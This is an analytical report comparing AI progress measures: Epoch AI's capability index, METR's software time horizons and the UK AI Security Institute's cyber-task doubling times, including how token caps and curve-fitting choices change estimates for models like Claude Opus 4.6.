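All these comparisons assume that a point on the index represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, and that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has equal units in this sense.

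The raw data are percentages, and the S-shaped curve determines how many index points separate a score of 27% from one of 50%. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% would give different distances, yet Ho and colleagues found that it fitted the scores about as well. Lewis regards this as a minor problem because the broad trend would look much the same. The larger problem is that the method assumes the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any scale that keeps that order is equally valid.

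If each ECI point above 130 counted as half a point, every model would keep its rank. But a rise of 15 points a year would become 7.5, and the acceleration of 2024 would disappear.

Ho and colleagues found that, on the index, the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found it less impressive. They suggest that the many notable models released in between made the change less striking, or that the scores of early models are unreliable. Lewis argues that the distances between scores come from the method's assumptions and need not match anyone's idea of progress.

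Time horizons have a real unit, the minute, but Lewis doesn't accept them as a measure of capability either. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to minutes, that 426-minute gain would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress in AI.

Lewis also suggests that the 2024 acceleration reflects a change in benchmarks. Many new ones appeared from that year on, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong. On average they are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. METR's suite has a similar break between the very short SWAA tasks and the longer HCAST tasks, which Lewis expects to separate models more sharply. The ECI and METR's series might therefore be distorted in the same way, in which case their agreement about 2024 would not be independent confirmation.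 WeirdML, a single benchmark with a shallow curve and no such break, showed no acceleration, as expected if Lewis is right.

Lewis acknowledges that the case is suggestive but far from proven. Steeper benchmarks need not distort the index, because α is meant to correct for steepness, and the same pattern would appear if the correction had worked. Recomputing the ECI separately from old and new benchmarks would test this, but Lewis didn't do so and points out that the results would be noisy. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random, 100 times, the rate of progress hardly changed, with a median of 0.54 units a year against 0.55 for the full set. This supports the estimate of the overall rate, but random selection keeps the mixture of old and new benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about the bend.

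If Lewis is right about units, nobody can say that AI capability itself began to improve twice as fast in 2024. The same objection applies to the rates of 14 and 6 points a year. The non-reasoning records run from 126 to 138 points and the reasoning records from 137 to 162, so a stretch in the upper part of the scale could explain the difference.

Stretching a scale doesn't change claims about order and dates. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and no non-reasoning model passed it until GPT-4.5, five and a half months later. A doubling time also remains meaningful as a measure of how fast the length of tasks that models can complete is growing. The choice of tests could still affect both kinds of claim.

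In the comments on the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, one person wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. Another was fairly certain that the ECI and time horizons express the same thing in different units, with steady gains on the index corresponding to exponential growth in task length. Epoch AI's own conversion fits this, since 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. The straight line and the exponential curve therefore don't conflict, but the conversion would not remove a distortion common to both series.

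A further reply pointed out that even temperature scales rest partly on convention, and that scientists and engineers judge a model by whether it predicts outcomes they need. There is some evidence that the ECI can predict outcomes. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion from capability to the logarithm of METR's time horizon on about 60% of the AI models that had both, checked it on the others, and reported that it explained 85% of the variation. But a time horizon is itself a test result, so being able to predict it doesn't show that the index can predict how useful a model will be at work.

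## The UK AI Security Institute's doubling times for cyber tasks

AISI estimates time horizons in one field, cybersecurity, by applying METR's method to its own tasks. In each task, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained computer system. AISI calls these tasks its narrow suite because they cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. Experts were timed working through over a third of the tasks, and AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long the rest would take.

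The suite had 96 tasks by July 2026, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI uses a subset of 70 for comparisons with older models. Of these, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, and 19 suit practitioners with three to ten years' experience. Only eight suit experts with more than ten years' experience, so the subset has the fewest tasks at the level where the newest models need testing.

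Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% time horizon, the kind AISI mostly quotes, was 16 minutes.

### The token cap

Each attempt ends after 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A model with more tokens can try more approaches and recover from more mistakes, so AISI keeps the limit fixed to compare models from different years. Without the limit, the newest models passed so many tasks that AISI could not calculate their time horizons.

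But the cap understates what models can do, especially newer ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets, up to 50 million tokens in AISI's tests. Models released before November 2025 and models released that month both improved, but the newer ones kept solving more tasks at budgets where the older ones had levelled off. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across several fields, using results from 71 cyber tasks and ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026.

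The cap lowers the measured performance of newer models more than that of older ones, so the trend understates how quickly models are improving when given ample resources. The cap also favors efficient models, since a model that needs half as many tokens for the same work will finish more tasks before reaching the limit.

The scaffold can matter as much as the token budget. In one experiment described in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI spent two weeks improving a single model's scaffold. The model then reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens it had needed before, which is comparable to multiplying the budget by nearly eight. AISI uses a simple scaffold for its time horizons, which lowers the scores further.

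### From eight months to 4.7

AISI first estimated the doubling time in November 2025 and published the estimate in the *Trends Report* a month later. In early 2023 the best models' 50% time horizon was under ten minutes, and by mid-2025 it had passed an hour. AISI gave the doubling time as roughly eight months, "as an estimated upper bound", so progress could have been faster.

The report's appendix suggests one reason for that caution. For some models released before 2025, AISI had tested a later version but plotted that version's score at the original's release date. If the later version was better, the plotted score was too high for that date, which made the estimated trend too shallow.

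In February 2026 AISI estimated a doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, 1.7 times the rate in the earlier estimate. New models, a later starting date and changes in method could all have contributed to the difference.

The November estimate was eight months at both the 50% and 80% time horizons, so the switch from 50% to 80% doesn't explain the difference. The change in how AISI obtained the human times is harder to rule out. Its first series used experts' estimates for every task, while the series it published in May 2026 used measured times for over a third of them. This would change the slope if the errors in the estimates varied with task length, but the published figures don't show whether they did.

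The later starting date probably explains most of the fall. In a separate series of cyber time horizons, Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The later start shortened Lyptus's figure by 42% without any new models or tasks, close to the 41% fall in AISI's figure.

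This could happen without any speed-up over the winter. Suppose that time horizons doubled every 13 months from March 2023 to September 2024, and every 4.7 months after that. Measured from the first point to the last, growth from March 2023 to July 2025 would have a doubling time of eight months, the same as AISI's November figure. Adding seven more months at the faster pace would lower the doubling time only to seven months. Dropping everything before September 2024 would lower it to 4.7 months.

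New models still mattered, because they provided enough data to estimate a trend over the shorter period. Without them, the trend would have run only from late 2024 to mid-2025, less than a year. Between November and February, developers released Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.2 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and AISI ran all five on its cyber tasks. Together, the two estimates are good evidence that progress since late 2024 was faster than the average since early 2023, but poor evidence that the pace nearly doubled in three months.

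### Leaving out one model at a time

AISI fits its trend to a small number of models, so a single wrong score might distort it. To test for this, AISI refitted the trend with each model left out in turn. The doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Removing one model made the trend line at most 15% steeper or 6% shallower.

Even if one model's score were completely wrong, the remaining models would still give a doubling time of between four and five months. But leaving out one model at a time can't detect an error that affects several models together. All the strongest models faced the same few long tasks, and if those tasks suit AI unusually well, this test won't reveal it. The test also doesn't cover models that AISI had yet to try.

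In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both performed well above the eight-month and 4.7-month doubling trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, which makes a large difference to forecasts.

AISI also could not say how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were. Mythos Preview passed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 passed five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap.

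Mythos Preview did not fail any long task, so none of AISI's 1,000 bootstrap resamples can contain such a failure. GPT-5.5 failed only one, and because any given task is missing from about 37% of the resamples, that failure is missing from about 37% of them too. By May, AISI could leave out any earlier model and still find much the same rate of progress, but its data put almost no upper bound on the scores of its two best models.

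AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through in many steps, give some further evidence about whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 is better. On a range called The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours, Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. If the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

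Results can differ even between versions of the same model. Anthropic gave AISI two versions of Mythos Preview, and only the newer one completed Cooling Tower. AISI notes that its estimate of the best models' abilities can change with later versions of the same model.

### The estimates of July 2026

In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* re-estimated the trend for models released over the past year, using two budgets. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports the doubling times.

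| Date of estimate | Period covered | Tokens per task | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | early 2023 to mid-2025 | | about 8 months, as an upper bound |
| February 2026 | since late 2024 | 2.5 million | 4.7 months |
| July 2026 | past year | 2.5 million | 67 to 91 days (2.2 to 3.0 months) |
| July 2026 | past year | 50 million | 40 to 50 days (1.3 to 1.6 months) |

AISI describes the trend at 50 million tokens as about 60% steeper than the one at 2.5 million. The midpoints of the two ranges give about 75%, so these figures are approximate.

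Even with the usual cap, the July estimate is far outside the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months from the leave-one-out test. As in February, both the models and the period had changed. An unusually high newest score affects the slope more when the fit covers a shorter period. Suppose a record-setting model comes out every three months and all of them lie on the 4.7-month line except the newest, whose time horizon is four times what the line predicts. A fit to the last seven models, covering a year and a half, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. A fit to the last five, covering one year, gives 2.9 months, which is within AISI's July range. The July figure is therefore compatible with a single large jump in April and doesn't establish a new steady rate.

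The token budget affects the slope because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each task, and found that a task taking a person ten times as long required roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore stops attempts at long tasks first, and the time horizons of the newest models depend heavily on those tasks.

The best models had an 80% time horizon of about 14 hours with 50 million tokens, compared with two hours under the usual cap. A slightly weaker recent model's time horizon rose from 40 minutes to four hours. These sevenfold and sixfold gains are too similar to change the slope of the trend line much. Most of the steepening probably comes from older models in the same period, which gained less from the extra tokens.

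The 14-hour figure needs some caution because it is longer than any task in the suite as of May, when AISI had said that time horizons without the cap were impossible to calculate. In July AISI used a penalised fit, which discourages extreme values and so produces a finite estimate even for a model that passes nearly every task. For such a model, the estimate depends partly on the strength of the penalty. The direction of the effect is more certain than the doubling time of 40 to 50 days, because newer models also gained more in plain success rates.

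An 80% time horizon depends on the whole curve, so failures on shorter tasks can pull it far below the longest tasks a model passes, as METR's altered record for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. This may explain why the figure for Mythos Preview was only two hours even though the model had already passed every task of eight to 12 hours under the same cap. The penalty and the tasks AISI uses could also have lowered the figure.

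Some comparisons between models stayed the same even though time horizons changed so much with the budget. In its July study of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, AISI identified the closed models that performed most like them. GLM-5.2 was similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was similar to Claude Opus 4.5. AISI got the same matches when it raised the cap from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million and used all 96 tasks instead of 70. The matches are too coarse to reveal small differences between neighbouring models. Still, they held while other models' time horizons rose six- or sevenfold, so a comparison can hold even when a model's level is badly understated.

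AISI has since built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, one of the new ranges, in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. AISI calls this a rapid advance since April. The result clearly separates the two newer models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't show which of the two is better. Passes and failures on one range also aren't enough to calculate a doubling time.

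## How closely the three rates agree

METR and AISI publish doubling times and Epoch AI publishes points per year, and each has revised its figures as new models came out. The main estimates are these:

| Body | Measure | Success level | Period covered | Date of estimate | Rate | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | software tasks, TH1 | 50% | 2019 to early 2025 | March 2025 | 7 months | 5.5 to 7.9 months |
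| METR | software tasks, TH1.1 | 50% | 2023 to late 2025 | January 2026 | 4.3 months | 3.5 to 5.3 months |
| METR | software tasks, TH1.1 | 50% | 2024 to late 2025 | January 2026 | 2.9 months | |
| METR's data, fitted by AISI | software tasks, TH1.1 | 80% | from September 2024 | May 2026 | 4.2 months | |
| METR | software tasks, TH2 | 50% | to November 2026 | November 2026 | 3.6 months | |
| AISI | cyber tasks | 50% and 80% | early 2023 to mid-2025 | November 2025 | about 8 months, as an upper bound | |
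| AISI | cyber tasks | 80% | late 2024 to February 2026 | February 2026 | 4.7 months | 4.1 to 5.0 months |
| AISI | cyber tasks | 80% | past year | July 2026 | 2.2 to 3.0 months | |
| Epoch AI | ECI | none | December 2021 to April 2024 | December 2025 | 8.3 points a year | |
| Epoch AI | ECI | none | April 2024 to December 2025 | December 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate |

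In the last column, METR's ranges are 95% bootstrap intervals, Epoch AI's is a 90% one, and AISI's shows only how the estimate changes when any one model is left out.

Most of the difference between METR's doubling time of seven months for software in general and AISI's 4.7 months for cyber tasks disappears when they are compared over roughly the same years. METR's figure goes back to 2019, while AISI's starts in late 2024, and growth in METR's own series was faster in the later years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (4.4 months) in the first part of 2025.

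### The best matched comparison

AISI made a more careful comparison in May 2026. It took METR's results, applied the same 80% success level it uses in its own series, and fitted a trend to the leading models from o1-preview onward. The doubling time was 4.2 months for software and 4.7 months for cyber. Progress in software was therefore slightly faster, the reverse of the order in the headline figures.

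The cyber doubling time is 12% longer than the software one. At these rates, time horizons grow by a factor of 7.2 in a year for software and 5.9 for cyber. The difference compounds, so after two years software time horizons would have grown about one and a half times as much as cyber ones.

This difference is well within the uncertainty. METR's 4.2 months falls inside AISI's range of 4.1 to 5.0, and that range is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. METR's interval for models since 2023 extends about 20% either side of its estimate. If both matched figures are uncertain by that much, and their errors are independent, the true cyber doubling time could be between 16% shorter and 49% longer than the software one. The data therefore don't rule out a moderate difference between the two fields.

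Other reasonable comparisons would have shown less agreement. METR's doubling time for models since 2024 is 2.9 months, and AISI's 4.7 months is 60% longer. METR's fit uses the 50% success level, includes the much weaker GPT-4o, and predates the correction of March 2026. Changing the window, success level and data edition within METR's series therefore changes the doubling time more than switching from METR's tasks to AISI's does. AISI was right to match its own start date and success level, but the close agreement depends on that choice.

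The two bodies' estimates agree well only for the period since late 2024. For early 2023 to mid-2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of about eight months. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, the record on METR's tasks doubled every 6.1 months on the TH1 scores and every 4.9 months on the TH1.1 scores. AISI called its eight months an upper bound, so the real gap may be smaller.

The agreement also becomes doubtful after April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview was far above AISI's trend, yet adding it to METR's series shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4.0. Neither body had enough hard tasks to measure the model properly. AISI's July estimate, with the usual token cap, implies that time horizons grow by a factor of 16 to 44 a year, while METR's November estimate implies a factor of about ten. These estimates cover different periods and tasks, so they are no more comparable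 than the doubling times of seven months and 4.7 months were.

Even the matched rates are not fully independent evidence. METR and AISI use the same method, test many of the same models and now share testing software, and METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks.

Equal doubling times also don't have to mean equal improvement. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks get little harder between 2 and 30 minutes, so doubling a time horizon within that range takes little extra ability. METR's 80% time horizons are roughly a fifth as long as its 50% ones, which puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 12 minutes and o3 at about 24, both within the range. AISI's cyber tasks may have no such range, or may have one at different task lengths.

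### Comparing an index with a doubling time

The ECI has no doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary. GPT-5's score of 150 is 1.15 times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130, but if the zero were set 100 points higher, the scores would be 50 and 30, and the ratio would be 1.67. METR avoids this problem by tying ability to human working time. Nguyen and Fithian cite the Lexile scale as a precedent, which similarly ties reading ability to an outside measure.

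Changing a scale's zero or unit doesn't change the date when a trend's slope changes, or the ratio of the new slope to the old one. Epoch AI found that the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after April 2024 as before, and that METR's time horizons grew 1.4 times as fast after October 2024 as before. Epoch AI describes the two results as consistent.

The ECI and METR's series both show progress accelerating in 2024, but they agree much less on how much it accelerated. METR's ratio of 1.4 is inside the ECI's interval of 1.3 to 3.1, although METR's date of October 2024 is two months after the end of the interval for the ECI's date. A speed-up of 1.4 times would shorten a doubling time of seven months to five, and time horizons would grow about fivefold in a year. With the ECI's estimate of 1.9 times, the doubling time would be 3.7 months and growth would be nearly tenfold.

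Converting the ECI's slope into a doubling time for METR's time horizon gives a closer match, but that agreement is built into the conversion. Epoch AI originally equated five ECI points with one doubling. At that rate, 8.3 points a year becomes a doubling time of 7.2 months and 15.5 points a year becomes 3.9 months, both very near METR's figures. The conversion came from models that had both kinds of score, so applying it to the ECI's slope largely returns the slope of METR's series for those models.

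### A second speed-up, at one company

In November 2026 METR reported a further acceleration at Anthropic. The company's scores on a benchmark index called the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's broader conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

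Epoch AI's index shows no such change, since the record rose at almost the same pace before and after GPT-5.

The two findings can both be right, because one follows a single developer and the other follows whichever developer is ahead. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's models improved by 12.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Sonnet 4.5 was still 3.6 points behind GPT-5. Between Sonnet 4.5 and Fable 5, which took the record, Anthropic's scores rose by at least 21 points a year, or about 1.7 times as fast. This calculation is rough because it combines scores from two editions of the index and depends on three models, but it suggests that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from moving from behind the leaders to the front, which would not speed up the overall record.

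That leaves open how much faster research at Anthropic has become. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on internal information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can compare the published scores, but they can't check the estimate of how much research has sped up.

### Other kinds of work

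METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared nine existing benchmarks to find out whether progress is similarly fast outside METR's own set of tasks. It used public scores and estimates of how long the tasks take people. When a benchmark had only a total score for each model, METR assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as in its own suite, and solved for the time horizon that would produce that total. On METR's own tasks, this shortcut usually gave a time horizon within 25% of the full method's.

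Time horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming doubled every two to six months. On a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, the time horizon doubled about every three months, which is sixteenfold growth in a year. For Tesla's self-driving system, it doubled about every 20 months, which is growth of about 50% in a year.

The self-driving figure comes from a different kind of data, the time between failures on the road, so the exact gap between it and the other figures means little. METR also warns that each benchmark's result is noisy. On AIME questions and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the shortcut gave steeper trends than more detailed data did. Measurement error probably explains some of the spread between two and six months, but it can hardly explain the difference between six months and 20.

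The sample may also make AI progress look faster and more uniform than it is. METR notes that people tend to build benchmarks for fields where they expect progress soon, and that benchmark tasks are easy to score and therefore easy to train on. METR also left out benchmarks where task length barely predicts difficulty. In one test of video understanding, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67% on clips of 30 to 60 minutes, a decline too small to give a meaningful time horizon. The sample also included little from management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

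In two other cases, time horizons grew at close to METR's rate but differed greatly in length. In tests of operating a computer through its screen or a web browser, they were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but grew at a similar rate. METR put these skills about two years behind. Early in 2026, time horizons estimated from the WeirdML benchmark were almost four times as long as METR's, with a similar doubling time of about five months. A factor of four is two doublings, or ten months of progress at that rate. If the factor stays constant, it doesn't change the growth rate, so estimates can agree on the rate while disagreeing widely about how long a task AI can complete today.

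Time horizons also grow more slowly when models can't write out their reasoning, doubling only about once a year in a 2026 study. Much of the faster growth found elsewhere may therefore depend on models being able to work through a problem, which both METR's and AISI's tests allow.

The strongest challenge to the agreed rate comes from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with time horizons derived from ECI scores. At 80% success, the derived time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would affect only the level of the estimates and not their growth rate, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's trend would predict.

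Four months is a short period for estimating a slope. At METR's latest rate, time horizons should grow by a factor of about 2.2 in that time, and a modest change in the mix of tasks could hide much of that growth, for example if staff hand over harder work as models get better. Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmarks overstate models' time horizons on everyday research work, but weaker evidence that progress on such work is slower than on benchmarks.

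Progress could plausibly be slower on work that people have to judge. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The METR and AISI rates match closely for models released since late 2024 that use tools to complete software or cyber tasks with checkable results. The ECI covers a wider range of tests and supports the finding that progress sped up in 2024, but it too leans towards programming and mathematics. None of the three bodies has a comparable rate for work that people have to judge.

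## Ranking models released close together: Claude Opus 4.6 and its rivals

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR published an estimate of its time horizon two weeks later. Aigazine reported the estimate as about 14.5 hours, with a 95% interval from 6 to 98 hours. That was about twice the time horizon of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released eight weeks earlier. On METR's trend, a doubling should have taken more than four months.

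METR's staff urged people not to read much into the 14.5-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. David Rein wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Joel Becker, also of METR, said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. An estimate of 8 hours would have put Opus 4.6 slightly ahead of GPT-5.2, while 20 hours would have been about three times GPT-5.2's estimate.

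### From 14.5 hours to 12

On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the estimate fell to 12 hours. Instead of the h and β that made a model's results most probable, the software had chosen the pair that gave the highest value of

C × (log of the probability of the recorded results) − β²

with C set to 10. The second term penalises steep curves, a technique called regularization, so every fitted curve came out a little too flat. METR has since raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

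A curve that is too flat makes the midpoint, which is the 50% time horizon, too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its results mainly determine the part of the curve to the left of the midpoint, and flattening the curve moves the midpoint towards longer tasks. The reverse happens for a weak model, which fails most of the tasks. The correction therefore lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. It raised the 80% time horizon of Opus 4.6 from 63 minutes to about 70, which corresponds to a rise in β from 0.53 to 0.59.

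The rate of progress hardly moved. METR's doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days in January and about 129 days after the correction and the addition of several models, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces figures from METR's data file. The same file has these scores for Opus 4.6 and the models released around it:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon, hours (95% interval) | 80% time horizon, minutes (95% interval) |
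|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 (32 to 132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 (27 to 170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 (3.9 to 11.6) | 90 (52 to 159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 (3.1 to 12.8) | 54 (24 to 109) |

In March METR had put the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 at 66 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day as Opus 4.6, and METR scored it lower.

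Opus 4.6 is far ahead at the 50% success level but second to Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80%. Its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer, so the two models' curves cross. The figures in the table imply that they cross at tasks of about two and a quarter hours, which either model has about a 73% chance of completing. Gemini 3.1 Pro is ahead on shorter tasks and Opus 4.6 on longer ones. Which model ranks higher in METR's data therefore depends on the success level, unless the difference in the curves' steepness is an error.

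### The shape of the curve

Alexander Barry of METR examined that possibility in the March note on modelling assumptions. In one test, Barry altered Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, which lowered its 50% time horizon from 12 hours to 9. The horizon changed this much because the fit heavily penalizes unexpected failures. It scores each result by the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. Failing a task that the model had a 99.9% chance of passing carries a penalty of 6.9 units, against 0.7 for failing a task at the 50% point, so one failure on a trivial task counts about as much as ten near the time horizon.

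The fit reduces this loss by flattening the curve, which affects the midpoint as the penalty did. By the formula, the curve for the real record gives Opus 4.6 a 98% chance of completing a one-minute task, and the curve for the altered record gives it 99.7%. Barry found a large drop in the 50% time horizon only for Opus 4.6, probably because it was closest to the limit of the task suite, with few longer tasks to keep the right-hand end of its curve low. In a close ranking, failing a few tasks that take people a minute could add hours to a strong model's time horizon relative to a rival's.

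Barry tried eleven other ways of turning the results into a curve:

- Four kept the logistic shape. One gave all models the same steepness, and another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, since people also make occasional mistakes on trivial tasks. A third added to this cap an allowance for repeated attempts at one task tending to have the same outcome. The fourth minimised squared errors, which makes surprising failures less costly.
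- Three used a different formula. Two were versions of the Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic. The third was the Weibull survival curve, borrowed from studies of how long people or machines last.
- Four followed the data without a fixed formula, for example by averaging the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length.

For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% time horizon and about 2 for the 80% time horizon. Most of the methods lowered the 50% estimate, and many raised the 80% estimate. Estimates for other models generally changed less.

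To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of similar tasks at a time, refitted the curve, and predicted the model's results on the missing family. The logistic curve with a common steepness predicted best on both error measures. Barry had first tried pulling each model's steepness towards the average. Predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, and in the limit this gives all models the same steepness. With so few tasks, estimating a separate steepness for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

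Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this in October. Using the same steepness for every model beat METR's usual method on eleven of the twelve measures of predictive accuracy. Their own flexible curve, which also had the same shape for every model, predicted even better. Barry had tried flexible curves without success. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because each model had its own curve.

Curves with a common steepness never cross, so a model that is ahead at 50% is also ahead at 80%. Barry's figures imply a 50% time horizon of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6 under this method, with β at about 0.84. GPT-5.2's curve is already almost that steep, so its 5.9 hours should change very little, and Opus 4.6's lead would shrink from 2.0 times to about 1.4 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro's curve is steeper than average. Flattening it would probably lengthen its 50% time horizon, bringing it even closer to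 Opus 4.6, the other February model.

### Which tasks count, and how long they are

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' 50% time horizons by 5 to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Most of this drop comes from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had a perfect record on only one of the five problems. On the other four, its success rates were 0%, 25%, 25% and 50%, while those of Opus 4.6 were 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Such a jump could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the problems in training, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. RE-Bench problems involve optimising a program or model, and Opus 4.6 is also particularly good at this kind of work elsewhere. Barry therefore treats the scores as legitimate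 and the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can matter.

If the scores are legitimate, the 7-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is no more correct than the 12-hour one. They come from two samples of tasks, one of which has more optimisation problems. On the sample that gave 12 hours, Opus 4.6's estimate is about 2.0 times GPT-5.2's. On the other, it is between 1.1 and 1.4 times GPT-5.2's, if GPT-5.2's estimate changed as little as most models' did.

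Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. To see how such errors affect the time horizons, Barry used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). This method adds further random errors of several sizes to the task lengths, 200 times for each size, and measures how much the time horizon changes on average. Extending that relationship backwards gives an estimate of what the time horizon would be if the task lengths had no errors.

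The result for Opus 4.6 was 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below METR's figure. But the extrapolation is uncertain. In the simulations, adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the time horizon by 150%. Barry could not rule out that the true correction was anywhere from zero to 60%. The errors made little difference to the 50% time horizons of models before Opus 4.5.

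| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| First published, February | 14.5 hours | 63 minutes |
| After the March correction | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes passed | 9 hours | over 2 hours |
| Common steepness | about 8.4 hours | about 96 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | about 51 minutes |
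| Private tasks, adjusted for errors in task length | 5.3 hours | 61 minutes |

The 50% figures range from 5.3 to 14.5 hours, though they all describe the same model and nearly all use the same attempts. They still lie within the interval METR published in March, but the lowest of Barry's other combinations, 5 hours 9 minutes, is just outside it. Barry concludes that the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis.

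The alternatives in the table are all below METR's 12 hours, so that figure looks more likely to be too high than too low. But METR's task lengths leave out people's failed attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that counting them raises time horizons by 28 to 47%. That would lengthen the rivals' time horizons as well, so it is of little help in judging whether Opus 4.6 was ahead of them.

Counting the tasks a model solved avoids the need for a curve. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) did not take the 12-hour estimate literally and looked instead at the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. This is good evidence that the model could do some day-long tasks, but ranking it would require the same count for its rivals.

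### Overlapping intervals

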